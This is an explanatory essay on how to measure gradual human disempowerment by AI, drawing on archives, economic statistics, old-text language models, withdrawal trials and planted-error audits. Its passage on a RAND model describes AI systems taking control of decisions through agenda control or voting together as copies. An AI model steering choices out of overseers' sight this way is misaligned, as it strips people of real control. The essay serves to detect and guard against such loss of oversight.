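Text from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, is valuable because hardly any of it came from a language model. Builders of sensitive radiation detectors looked for old steel for a similar reason. Furnaces draw in air, which has carried traces of radioactive fallout since 1945, so for decades they sought steel from ships that had sunk earlier. Printed text is safest, because anyone who wanted to falsify a book would have to change the copies in every library.

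Old text also has errors. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that surviving documents over-represent people who could write and had connections to institutions. Official minutes also leave out phone calls that settled a matter beforehand. If ministers in 2015 often signed whatever a lobbyist had drafted, the files may exaggerate how much the ministers decided, and a later comparison would then exaggerate how much influence they had lost. But these errors predate AI, so they don't grow as AI's role grows.

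People can also study old text without AI's help, even when there is too much to read in full, by taking a sample. For example, a historian could read 400 files drawn at random from a million. If ministers had rewritten 30% of the drafts in her sample, the true share would very probably be between 25% and 35%.

Getting a later figure to compare with the starting level is harder. Robyn Speer, a computational linguist, maintained a dataset of how often people use words in dozens of languages, much of it counted from the web. In 2024 she stopped updating it because so much of the web now came from AI. The dataset still shows how common a word was in 2021, but it has no later figures. The ministry's old regulations likewise give only the starting level. To measure a change, the ministry must also keep its new drafts, with a record of who wrote what.

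### Web archives

Much of what newspapers and governments have published since the 1990s exists only online, where its owner can edit or delete it. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library in San Francisco, keeps dated copies in its Wayback Machine. News publishers have begun to limit its access because they fear that AI companies will take articles from the archive to train their models. *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) lists the newspaper chains McClatchy, Advance Local and Tribune Publishing among them. The *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and USA Today Co. had already imposed limits.

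Some of these limits can cause permanent losses, while others are reversible. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* cites a count of 23 major news sites that block the program the archive commonly uses to copy pages. If nobody else copies a page before it changes, the original is permanently lost. The *Guardian* lets the program copy its articles but filters them out of the Wayback Machine's public interface. This makes them harder for ordinary people to find, but a later agreement could restore access.

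The archive therefore covers pages from 2015 well and pages from 2026 less well, when a record of the change would be most useful. It also fails the test about errors, because AI is causing the gaps. As AI companies' demand for news articles grows, publishers have more reason to block archivists, and the local papers that block them are often the only ones that report on a town council. Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, gives the archive's side of the dispute in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026).

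A law can make an archive less dependent on publishers' goodwill. Since 2013 the British Library and a few other libraries have had a legal right to copy British websites without asking permission. But people can mostly read the copies only inside those libraries, and a criminal cyberattack on the British Library in October 2023 made its web archive unavailable for a long time. That outage had nothing to do with publishers' fear of AI, which can affect archives that rely on their goodwill, so a page missing from one kind of archive may well survive in the other.

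### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can also train a language model on only old text and then question it. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built the largest such model so far. *Introducing talkie* reports that it learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931. Duvenaud wants to use such models to test forecasts. He told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that researchers could ask a 1930 model how likely various headlines from 1940 were, improve their method until it did well, and then use the same method with a 2025 model to forecast 2035.

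A frozen model could also help with shifting baselines, because its sense of what is normal stays where it was. Researchers already measure how surprising a piece of text is to a model. If the model gives a text of $n$ bytes the probability $p$, the surprise is

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 p}{n}.$$

Suppose a 100-byte sentence about a minister signing a law that AI had drafted scored 2.0 bits per byte under a language model trained on text up to 2019, and 1.8 under one trained on text up to 2029. The later model would assign the sentence a probability about a million ($2^{20}$) times higher. Someone who had grown used to such laws could see from this that they had once seemed strange.

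Nobody has run that comparison, but the method works on known events. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on text from 1700 to 1913 and computed its surprise scores for 2,344 historical events. For three old-text models, including theirs and talkie, the scores were higher for events from about each model's cutoff date onwards. For a modern model, they stayed flat. Writing style can distort such a measure. When the researchers rewrote a modern multiple-choice test in the prose of the 1800s, a modern model's accuracy fell from 66% to 54%, although the two versions were meant to be equally hard. An old-text model may therefore give a sentence a high surprise score because its wording is new, even if the practice it describes is not.

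The models are also less accurate about the past than their training might suggest. Luo and colleagues tested theirs on 576 events from before its cutoff, and the best version gave the right year and some correct detail for 6.2%. Talkie did so for 34.5% of the events before its own cutoff. Old-text models can also invent statistics. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. When given a phrase about Jews in Galicia to continue, one of them imitated a demographic report and gave a figure of 700,000 foreign Jews, then three lines later 82,000 Jews in the whole province. It also reproduced the antisemitism of the period, which is useful evidence about old assumptions, but people have to go to the documents for old numbers.

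A model's cutoff date is a poor guide to how old its outlook is. The Decoder's *here is what an llm that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that when someone asked talkie, a model with a 1930 cutoff, about the world of 2026, it described steamships that linked London and New York in ten days. The fastest liners already crossed the Atlantic in about five days by 1930. Talkie's answer was probably out of date because the model had learned from many older books. A model with a 2021 cutoff would similarly mix the assumptions of 2021 with those of several earlier decades, so it could not represent the public of any one year.

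A model that blends the views of different groups could not stand in for any one of them. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930, and most of the harder ones must be answered from the viewpoint of a particular kind of writer. One question is how important Thomas Macaulay, a British official, was to Western education in India. A government commission under British rule gave Macaulay the credit in 1882, but an Indian nationalist historian wrote in 1922 that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memorandum.

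When the researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to real and false answers, talkie did best. On questions that called for a short passage in a writer's voice, it gave the real answer a higher probability than the false ones 25% of the time, compared with 9% for a much larger modern model. When the models had to write their own answers, commercial models did better than those trained on old text, but none was fully persuasive.

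Modern text can also get into the training data of a model meant to learn only from old documents. Luo and colleagues found that their model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced the leak to a periodical that a library had catalogued, later volumes included, under the year it began. Such leaks were rare, appearing in about one in a thousand questions about later events by the strict standard. But the team warns that later social values could also leak in and would be much harder to detect. Training a model for conversation adds another risk, because developers often use a modern AI system to do it. Luo and colleagues partly avoided this by building the model's training answers only from words in the old documents.

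Asking a present-day model to imitate a past perspective is easier, but it makes the evidence depend on a present-day system again. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, 2025) reports that a modern model tuned on old prose could fool an automated judge, but human readers could still tell its writing from real period prose.

An old-text model does well on the test of origin if its makers check the dates of its texts and keep modern AI out of the later training. Its errors mostly come from which texts survived. But nobody can read a model directly. Luo's team and Underwood's both used modern AI systems to grade some of the answers, although Underwood's also asked six people to check part of the grading. Such a model is best used to suggest what people once took for granted, which a historian can then check in the original texts.

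### Labour's share of income

Official statistics can supply the later measurements that an archive lacks. Kulveit and colleagues name labour's share of GDP as one measure of human influence over the economy, and describe it as stable at around 60% in the United States. The December 2026 *International Business Times* article *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* reported that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 was on track to be the first year below 50% since records began in 1929.

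Anyone who treated these as two readings of one series would conclude that workers had lost a sixth of their share in a year or two. They are different series. Gross domestic income is the total income earned from production and in principle equals GDP, so the gap comes mainly from what counts as labour and what each series leaves out. Take an invented economy with an income of 100:

| Where the income goes | Amount |
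|---|---|
| Employees' pay and benefits | 50 |
| Self-employed people's income | 8 |
| Taxes on production and imports | 7 |
| Depreciation of buildings and equipment | 16 |
| Profits, interest and rent | 19 |

Employees receive 49.6% of the total, but many economists would also count most of a self-employed plumber's income as labour's. If three-quarters of the 8% that goes to the self-employed is pay for work, labour's share is about 56%. If economists also leave out taxes, which are 7% of the total and go to neither workers nor owners, it is about 60%. Someone looking for a trend has to compare 49.6% with earlier values of the same series.

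That series has fallen, but it peaked around 1970 and most of the decline came before language models existed. Economists have blamed cheaper machinery, foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. Depreciation could also have contributed to the recent part of the fall, because computer chips lose their value quickly and a boom in building data centres adds to it. If depreciation in the invented economy rose from 16 to 18 while pay, profit and everything else stayed the same, employees' share would drop from 50% to 49%. Higher tariffs could also lower the share, since customs duties are among the taxes in the table. The quarterly figure is also provisional.

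AI might still be part of the explanation, but the national figure alone can't show whether it is replacing workers. If it were, the fall should be steepest in the industries that use AI most, and pay or employment should be weakening for the tasks AI can do.

Even a fall that AI did cause would be imperfect evidence of lost influence. Income that no longer goes to workers goes first to owners, who are also people, so influence initially moves from some people to others. The figure also counts one engineer's $50 million pay package the same as the wages of several hundred nurses. And pay is a poor guide to leverage. Air traffic controllers earn a tiny part of what passengers spend on flying, yet they can ground every plane by refusing to work. A falling share also doesn't mean workers are getting poorer. In a follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, Raymond Douglas,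 one of the 2025 paper's authors, reports that some people objected to the paper on similar grounds, arguing that the "pie of prosperity" will grow faster than the human slice shrinks.

Labour's share of income is an unusually independent measure. Statisticians settled the main definitions decades ago, anyone can read a percentage, and the wage figures come largely from reports that employers must file for unemployment insurance. These reports cover more than 95% of American jobs. They contain mistakes, but AI summaries of the news could have caused hardly any of them. Labour's share is trustworthy evidence of who gets the income, though it reflects who has influence only indirectly.

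### Whether the statistics will keep coming

Fewer people now answer the surveys behind many official figures. The monthly household survey that produces the American unemployment rate got answers from about 90% of eligible households in 2013 and fewer than 70% in 2025. In Britain, the response rate for the equivalent survey fell below 20% in 2023, and that October the Office for National Statistics suspended the usual estimates based on it.

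A low response rate matters only if people who answer differ from those who don't. Let $r$ be the response rate, $\bar{y}_a$ the average among people who answer, and $\bar{y}_n$ the average among people who don't. Before any correction, the error in the survey's average is

$$(1-r)\,(\bar{y}_a-\bar{y}_n).$$

If people who answer a survey differ from those who don't by 5 percentage points, the error is half a point at a response rate of 90%, 1.5 points at 70% and 4 points at 20%. Statisticians correct for differences they know about, such as age. But they have no old records to help them correct the answers to a new question about whether people feel in control of their work.

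Response rates were falling long before chatbots, so this error has causes separate from AI. But an agency short of replies may fill the gaps with estimates from a statistical model, and a model trained on data from earlier years will tend to reproduce their patterns. If AI had changed how people work in the meantime, the estimates could hide some of the change.

Statistical agencies also face budget cuts and political pressure. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics lost nearly a fifth of its budget, after inflation, over roughly the fifteen years to 2024. In 2025 it stopped collecting prices in three cities because it lacked the resources. That August President Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after the bureau published weak job figures, and accused her without evidence of rigging them. In October a government shutdown halted the household survey, so the country has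 no unemployment rate for that month, the first gap since the monthly series began in 1948.

AI caused none of this, and the public knew about all of it within days. A government that needed its people less might also have less reason to pay for statistics on how they were doing, so the gaps in the statistics and the loss of influence would have a common cause. There is no evidence of this yet. The more immediate use of AI is sorting survey replies into categories, as the bureau does with descriptions of workplace injuries. An agency can check the AI's work cheaply by having people sort a few thousand randomly chosen replies by hand each year.

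### Measures designed for the purpose

Since existing statistics were designed for other purposes, Kulveit and colleagues also propose new ones. For the economy, they suggest tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Their cultural measures include the share of popular content that AI creates, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI have become. For politics, they suggest tracking AI's role in making policy and whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes. They would also track how complicated laws are, since people can't easily control laws they can't understand.

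These proposals differ widely on the three tests. People can measure the length and complexity of laws by hand, using statute books that go back centuries. This measure is independent but not very informative, because laws were growing longer well before AI. The share of content that AI creates is more relevant, but people usually need an AI detector to measure it, as Russell and colleagues did with newspapers. If language models come to write more like people, the detector will miss more of their text, and the measured share could fall while the real share rises.

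Whether democratic procedures work is the most important of these questions and perhaps the hardest to measure. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed changes in American policy from 1981 to 2002 with what people of different incomes wanted. They concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence after accounting for the wishes of the rich and of interest groups. Critics reply that middle-income and rich Americans mostly wanted the same things. If Gilens and Page are right, the measured influence of average citizens starts so near zero that a further loss would hardly show.

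Experts who rate countries for indices of democracy can drift in what they call free or fair. V-Dem, a project based in Sweden that produces such indices, partly solves this problem by having many of its experts also rate short descriptions of imaginary countries. If one expert rates the same imaginary country more harshly than another does, V-Dem can adjust for the difference. Experts could rate imaginary ministries in the same way, some run by people and some largely by AI. If their successors in 2040 gave the same ministries better ratings, the standard would have shifted, even if nobody had noticed.

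No index of disempowerment itself seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In August 2025 Duvenaud told Wiblin that his co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud called this a very hard problem because its makers have to define what it means for a group to want something, then work out what would have happened if the group had wanted something else. *Tracking AI Influence*, a small public website, has the more modest task of collecting indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society.

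### A committee, counted in coalitions

The most precise proposal so far comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle an outcome when they all agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. The paper proposes measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

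In an invented example, five officials decide by majority vote which regulations a ministry will adopt. Any three of them can decide the outcome, so there are ten minimal coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people could lose control of such a committee.

Under AI enfranchisement, AI systems become members. Suppose the ministry replaces the officials with AI systems one at a time. When $h$ people are left, there are $\binom{h}{3}$ three-member coalitions that contain only people.

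| People | AI systems | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

Each replacement takes one of the five seats from people, but the first also removes six of the ten three-person coalitions that could win a vote without AI. After the second, people still hold a majority of the seats, but they can win without AI only if all three agree. A newspaper that reported the share of seats would make the change look steadier than it is.

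Human disenfranchisement means that fewer people take part. If two of the committee's five officials retire and the ministry abolishes their seats, any two of the remaining three can decide. If only one official is left, she decides alone. The committee is still entirely human, but the smallest group that can decide has shrunk from three people to one.

Under AI agenda control, people still cast all the votes, but an AI system chooses the options. Suppose it picks three of twenty possible regulations for the officials to choose from. All ten coalitions still contain only people, so the table would show no change. But if all five officials would have preferred one of the other seventeen, they can't choose it and may never learn that it existed. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three and says it would be practically invisible.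 If the ministry keeps the discarded options, though, an auditor could detect it by showing the officials a few at random and recording how often they would have picked one.

Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Observers can measure how far they are from that state, but they also need to know who is in the coalition, since a human dictator would fit the same description. The committee could reach such a state sooner than the table suggests. If the three AI systems in its fourth row were copies of one model and always voted alike, they would win every vote, and the nine mixed coalitions would have no effect on the outcome. Even models from different companies share many of their mistakes, so a count of coalitions should allow for members that tend to vote together.

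Few real decisions are as clear-cut as a committee vote. A minister may have the sole legal power to approve a regulation but sign whatever AI drafts. She is decisive by law, and anyone can check that without AI. Checking whether she is decisive in practice requires judging what would have happened if she had objected, which is the difficulty Duvenaud described. The legal version of the measure therefore passes the three tests best but is also the most likely to miss a loss of human influence.

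Boudreaux suggests some signs that are easier to observe: how often people override AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI handles. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits", which would assess how each new model might affect human decision-making.

Two offices can have the same override rate even if one catches a much larger share of its AI's mistakes. Suppose each office receives 1,000 recommendations. In one, the AI makes 10 mistakes and the officials catch them all. In the other, it makes 100 and the officials catch 10. Both offices report an override rate of 1%. Planting known errors and counting how many the officials find could distinguish the two offices.

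### Using AI more without losing influence

Many of the proposed measures record how much people use AI, but people can use AI heavily without losing influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes this objection, giving the example of programmers who have AI write all their code but may be building exactly what they want, faster than ever. Boudreaux says that AI has in many ways increased his own agency, because he can now make apps and simulations he never expected to be able to. An index that rose with every such use would count a new skill as a loss, and the people it described would have good reason to ignore it.

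One mathematical definition of power takes many possible goals and averages how well someone in a given position could achieve them. A post that discusses this definition gives a counterexample in which an AI system hands a person a remote control for the universe without telling her what the buttons do. Suppose there are four buttons, each producing a different outcome, and she wants one of those outcomes. She gets it every time if she knows what the buttons do, but only a quarter of the time if she has to guess and has one try. A definition that assumes she makes the best possible choice for each goal would give her the maximum score in both cases.

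The post therefore also suggests testing whether people can predict what a system will do. An official could write down what she expects the AI to recommend before she sees its answer, and the ministry could track how often she was right without using AI. An official who can't predict the system's recommendations is poorly placed to steer it, though being able to predict them doesn't mean she can control it.

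The post also includes a simpler measure, which is to ask people whether they feel in control. Their answers should probably carry less weight, because Claude users rated conversations with potential for disempowerment more favourably than conversations in general. Interviews can reveal more, because an interviewer can ask a programmer to explain what the code does and why she accepted it.

*AI for Human Agency*, a research agenda, separates three losses that a single figure for AI use would combine. People may stop being able to follow how decisions are made, they may become unable to decide without AI, or their decisions may stop affecting what happens. Two ministries that both draft every regulation with AI could differ on all three. Officials in one might understand each clause, be able to write it without AI, and see their changes become law.

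Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations also measure whether they could restore human decision-making. Organisations can't measure this from software logs, because the logs record what people did with AI available. The two ministries would have to withdraw AI temporarily and see what their officials could still do.

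## People, places and trials that do without AI

A ministry can find out what its officials could do without AI by studying people who don't use it, or by taking it away from people who do. Both methods get harder as AI spreads, because there are fewer people who have never used it and more who refuse to give it up.

### Groups that use little AI

The possible comparisons differ in what they could reveal, how long they would last and who would pay for them.

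| Comparison | What it could reveal | How long it could last | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older and retired officials | How people did the work unaided, and how well | A few decades at most | Their fees and their colleagues' time |
| Communities that restrict technology | Whether people can refuse a technology together | Possibly generations | Less schooling and fewer careers |
| Institutions that keep some work human | How unaided work compares with AI-assisted work | As long as a rule or a budget protects it | Slower or more expensive work |
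| Countries with low adoption | How work and politics develop with less AI | Probably years, not decades | Benefits that their people go without |

An official who retired in 2021 could write a regulation this year without AI, and the ministry could compare it with one written by a colleague who uses AI. She could also describe what the files leave out. But the people willing to come back were probably good at the job and enjoyed it, so their work would make the past look better than it was.

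The Amish, a Christian group of more than 400,000 people who live mostly in the United States, are the best-known community that restricts technology. Each congregation agrees on which technologies to allow, and some have let a member try a device for a while before deciding whether it was good for the community. People can evidently judge a technology together by its total effect, which Quinn's self-torturer fails to do because he considers one step at a time. The Amish population also doubles about every 20 years, so a community can refuse some technologies and still grow.

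The Amish are poor stand-ins for everyone else, though. They choose as young adults whether to be baptised, and those who dislike the rules can leave, so those who stay are unusually content with them. Amish children normally leave school at about 14, and few Amish hold public office. A researcher could study the Amish to learn whom people ask for advice when they have no chatbot, but would learn very little about how a government works without AI.

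The Amish also depend on the economy around them. Many sell furniture or building work to outsiders, and they use ordinary hospitals. If AI ran those hospitals and the customers lived on state payments, Amish families could lose influence along with everyone else, even if they still ploughed with horses. Their right to end schooling early also depends on an outside institution, the US Supreme Court, which upheld it in 1972.

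Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, but tournaments still ban their use during games because spectators want to watch people play. This kind of human work survives competition from machines because customers are paying for the human. But grandmasters prepare with chess programs, so AI partly shapes even the moves they make unaided. Similarly, AI would still influence the reporting of a newspaper that banned it from the newsroom if its reporters' sources all used it.

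Countries with low AI adoption tend to be poorer and to have worse internet connections, so many things could explain why their politics differ from those of a high-adoption country such as Denmark. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing how much each country has changed, but this method assumes that AI hasn't affected the comparison country. Suppose citizens' influence falls by 20 points in a country whose government uses AI, and by 5 points in one whose government doesn't but whose officials read AI-written research. Researchers would estimate that AI had reduced influence by 15 points. If the losses later reached 40 and 30 points, the estimate would drop to 10, so AI's effect would seem to be shrinking even though influence had fallen further in both countries. There is also an ethical problem, because no one should want to prolong a comparison that exists because people can't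 afford something useful.

### Taking AI away for a while

An official who is asked how much she depends on AI has to imagine doing work she no longer does. Removing AI lets her and the person asking see how much she does depend on it. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten heavy users in South Korea, mostly students, gave up language models for four working days and kept diaries. They often underestimated how long tasks would take without AI. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial made the opposite mistake and overestimated how much time AI saved them, so researchers can't apply a simple correction to people's own estimates.

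The participants also put tasks off until they could use AI again. One said she would not have joined in a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. A short trial can make going without AI look easier than it is, because people can postpone the hardest work or choose not to take part.

What withdrawal measures needs some unpacking. Let $A$ be how well a person works with AI, $B$ how well she works just after losing it, and $N$ how well she would work unaided if she had never used it. Then

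$$A - B = (A - N) + (N - B).$$

The drop $A-B$ is the sum of the help AI gives, $A-N$, and any ability or persistence she has lost by using it, $N-B$. If using AI has taught her something, $N-B$ is negative. A ministry that switches AI off can observe $A-B$, but to estimate $N$ it needs people who haven't used AI.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested 354 Americans on 15 fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant for the first 12 and then lost it without warning, while the rest worked unaided throughout. On the last three problems, which were the same for everyone, those who had lost the assistant solved 57% on average, compared with 73% for the unaided group. Those who had lost it also skipped more problems (20% against 11%).

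Part of that gap may be an artefact. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. When they repeated the experiment with an unaided test at the start, the gap shrank to 6 points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. People who said they had mostly asked for answers did worse than those who had asked for hints, but participants chose for themselves how to use the AI. Ten minutes or so with a chatbot also seems unlikely to erode anyone's arithmetic. The AI may instead have made participants less willing to try, since they earned the same however many problems they solved.

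Using AI can also leave people better at working alone. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates write an essay on an unfamiliar topic with or without AI, then tested them unaided. Those who had used AI scored higher, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who had used AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them. So officials who ask AI to explain laws might do better in a withdrawal test than those who ask it to write them.

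Larger groups of people have lost access to AI by accident or by official order. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, which was unavailable there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. Meanwhile, more people in Italy began using tools that get around such bans.

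A later analysis by the same two economists, *The heterogeneous productivity effects of generative AI*, covered 36,000 users of the programming site GitHub and had quite different results. After the ban, less experienced Italians produced more and better work, while experienced ones were mostly unaffected. This may be because the early ChatGPT made mistakes that a beginner could easily miss. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in firms more exposed to the technology underperformed those in less exposed firms by around 9% during the ban. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and are weak evidence of how well a firm's staff could work during the ban.

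Italy's ban came four months after ChatGPT's launch, when hardly anyone had had time to forget how to work without it. People adapted quickly to losing a tool that was still new, but a ban today would be a much harder test of their ability to cope.

Service outages are shorter but harder to evade. *Generative AI and the stock market* (Chong) describes research by Lin Pengkai and colleagues on eight ChatGPT outages in 2023, which lasted two hours on average. The volume of American share trading fell roughly 10% below its usual level. The drop began about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) reports that trading by ordinary investors falls by 5.6% during outages. Few investors would have volunteered how much they relied on a chatbot in early 2023, but the outages gave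 a rough figure without asking them. Many users can now switch to another service when one fails, so the same method would understate their reliance on AI in general.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day between May and July 2026. A browser extension blocked over 30 services. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues things they would normally have asked AI. Hours worked did not differ significantly between the groups, but the researchers didn't measure how much people got done.

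About 81% of those who finished the 14-day abstention complied fully, and more people dropped out of the one-day group than out of the 14-day group. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded people who felt they couldn't.

Such exclusions can badly distort a measure of dependence. Suppose half of a ministry's officials would lose 10% of their output without AI and the other half would lose 60%, so the average loss is 35%. If 90% of the less dependent officials volunteer for a trial but only 10% of the others do, the average loss measured in the trial is 15%. METR had this problem with programmers, some of whom abandoned tasks they had to do without AI, including one who finished none of them. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it now suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

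Paying people to go without AI is becoming more expensive. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) asked American users whether they would give up AI for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum. It estimates that half would have agreed for about $3 in July 2025, and for about $11 by March 2026. The average was much higher, at $124.50, because some people valued AI very highly, and 12% refused even the largest offer of $500. The choices were hypothetical, and an employer could order a trial instead of paying people to join one. But the figures suggest that a trial without AI would cost less now than later.

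Zhao and colleagues point out another reason to hurry. As people who don't use AI become scarce, researchers lose the chance to compare new users with people who never started. Withdrawal trials can continue after that, but they will measure only $A-B$, which shows how badly people cope without AI. Researchers would struggle to tell how much of that is lost ability.

### Fallbacks that people practise

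Pilots and power engineers have kept up skills they rarely need. Airline pilots fly by hand for only a small part of most flights, and they regularly practise emergencies in a simulator. In 2014 Stephen Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and read their instruments quite well, even though many said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display and working out which instrument had failed.

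If officials are like pilots, one who can still write a tidy clause may no longer be able to tell what the regulation leaves out. So a drill would have to include a problem that nobody has defined for her in advance. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) raises the same worry about people who supervise AI, because they stay competent by doing work that AI now does for them.

A black start, the process of restarting a power grid after a complete shutdown, is a better model for an institution. Most power stations need electricity to start up, so grid operators rely on a few, often hydroelectric, that can start without outside power. These supply power to the next station, and engineers then reconnect the network piece by piece, keeping supply and demand in balance. American rules require operators to test their black-start stations at least every three years. Spain and Portugal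 lost nearly all their power on 28 April 2025. Engineers restored it by early the next morning, with help from black-start stations and from lines to France and Morocco.

Grid operators practise for a national blackout by testing single stations and rehearsing the rest on simulators, rather than by cutting power to a whole country. A ministry could likewise have one department work without AI for a month each year. That wouldn't show what would happen if every department and all the firms they deal with lost AI at once. When Spain's grid failed, its neighbours still had electricity to supply, but a ministry could find that nobody else remembers how to do the work either.

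### Planted errors

Taking AI away tests whether people can do the work themselves. In many offices they now check AI's work instead, and a supervisor can test how well they check it by planting errors for them to find.

For decades, airports have tested screeners with software that inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. The screener immediately learns that the threat was fictional and examines the bag again without it. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) describes a planned study for the American aviation regulator on whether such images were as realistic as real threats.

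*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. It compared the screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of these attempts, and those who were better at spotting planted images were also better at catching the real items. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the planted images went with nearly 50% better odds of catching a real item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

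Testing screeners with planted images has weaknesses, and a ministry using the method would face all of them. Screeners at another airport judged about a third of the planted images unrealistic. At the airport in the study, scores rose gradually over the four years, either because the screeners improved or because they had come to recognise the images. Because most scores were then near the maximum, reliably telling good screeners from bad ones took 189 images per person, up from 93 at the start.

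An office that reviews regulations would struggle to collect that many. If the true detection rate is $p$ and officials see $n$ planted errors, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Suppose an office reviews 1,000 AI drafts a year, and 30 of them contain planted errors, about the same proportion as at the airport. If officials catch 80% of the planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 94%. The office would need several years of data, or data from other offices, to notice a modest decline.

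Planting errors also changes how well people catch them, mostly for the better, because errors that are less rare are harder to miss. The measured detection rate may therefore be higher than in an office that plants none, which is a good reason to keep planting errors after the study ends.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes this kind of test for people who supervise AI. A comment below the post objects that testers will tend to plant the failures they expect, and will miss failures that happen after somebody has spotted the problem, as when an institution responds slowly or fears legal liability if it acts. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls a related condition "fictional human oversight", in which a person reviews the AI's decisions but lacks the time, authority or incentive to change them. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe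 AI Deployment*, similarly describe systems that include a human to tick a box but were not designed to respect that person's judgement.

A ministry could answer part of the objection by tracking what happens to each planted case after the official reviews it. If officials flag 90% of the errors but their managers stop only half of the flagged drafts in time, the ministry as a whole catches 45%. Somebody would have to intercept the other drafts before they became law. An institution reluctant to act on errors may also be reluctant to run such a test, so an outside auditor would probably have to insist on it.

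Even a perfect score for catching errors would leave out a good deal of influence. An official might catch every false statement in the AI's drafts but have no say in which problems the ministry tackles. This limit matters less for airport screeners, who aren't expected to choose who flies.

### Paying for people nobody needs

Competition tends to remove these comparisons. A law firm that keeps a team working without AI pays for it, while others also benefit from learning what lawyers can still do unaided. Suppose the team costs €1 million a year and the knowledge is worth €50,000 to each of 100 firms. The knowledge is worth €5 million in total, five times what the team costs, but no single firm would pay for the team.

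Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they pay and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Governments commonly fund such goods or require someone to provide them. Electricity customers, for example, pay for black-start capacity through their bills, though they hope never to use it. A government could also pay for some courts, newsrooms and ministry teams to work without AI, long before people agree on how likely disempowerment is.

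A rule can preserve a skill as well as a budget can. The US Naval Academy dropped its course on navigating by the stars in 1998, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it pointless. It brought the course back in 2015 because it feared that enemies might disrupt the satellites. The US Merchant Marine Academy never stopped teaching the subject, because its students needed it to pass the Coast Guard's licensing exam.

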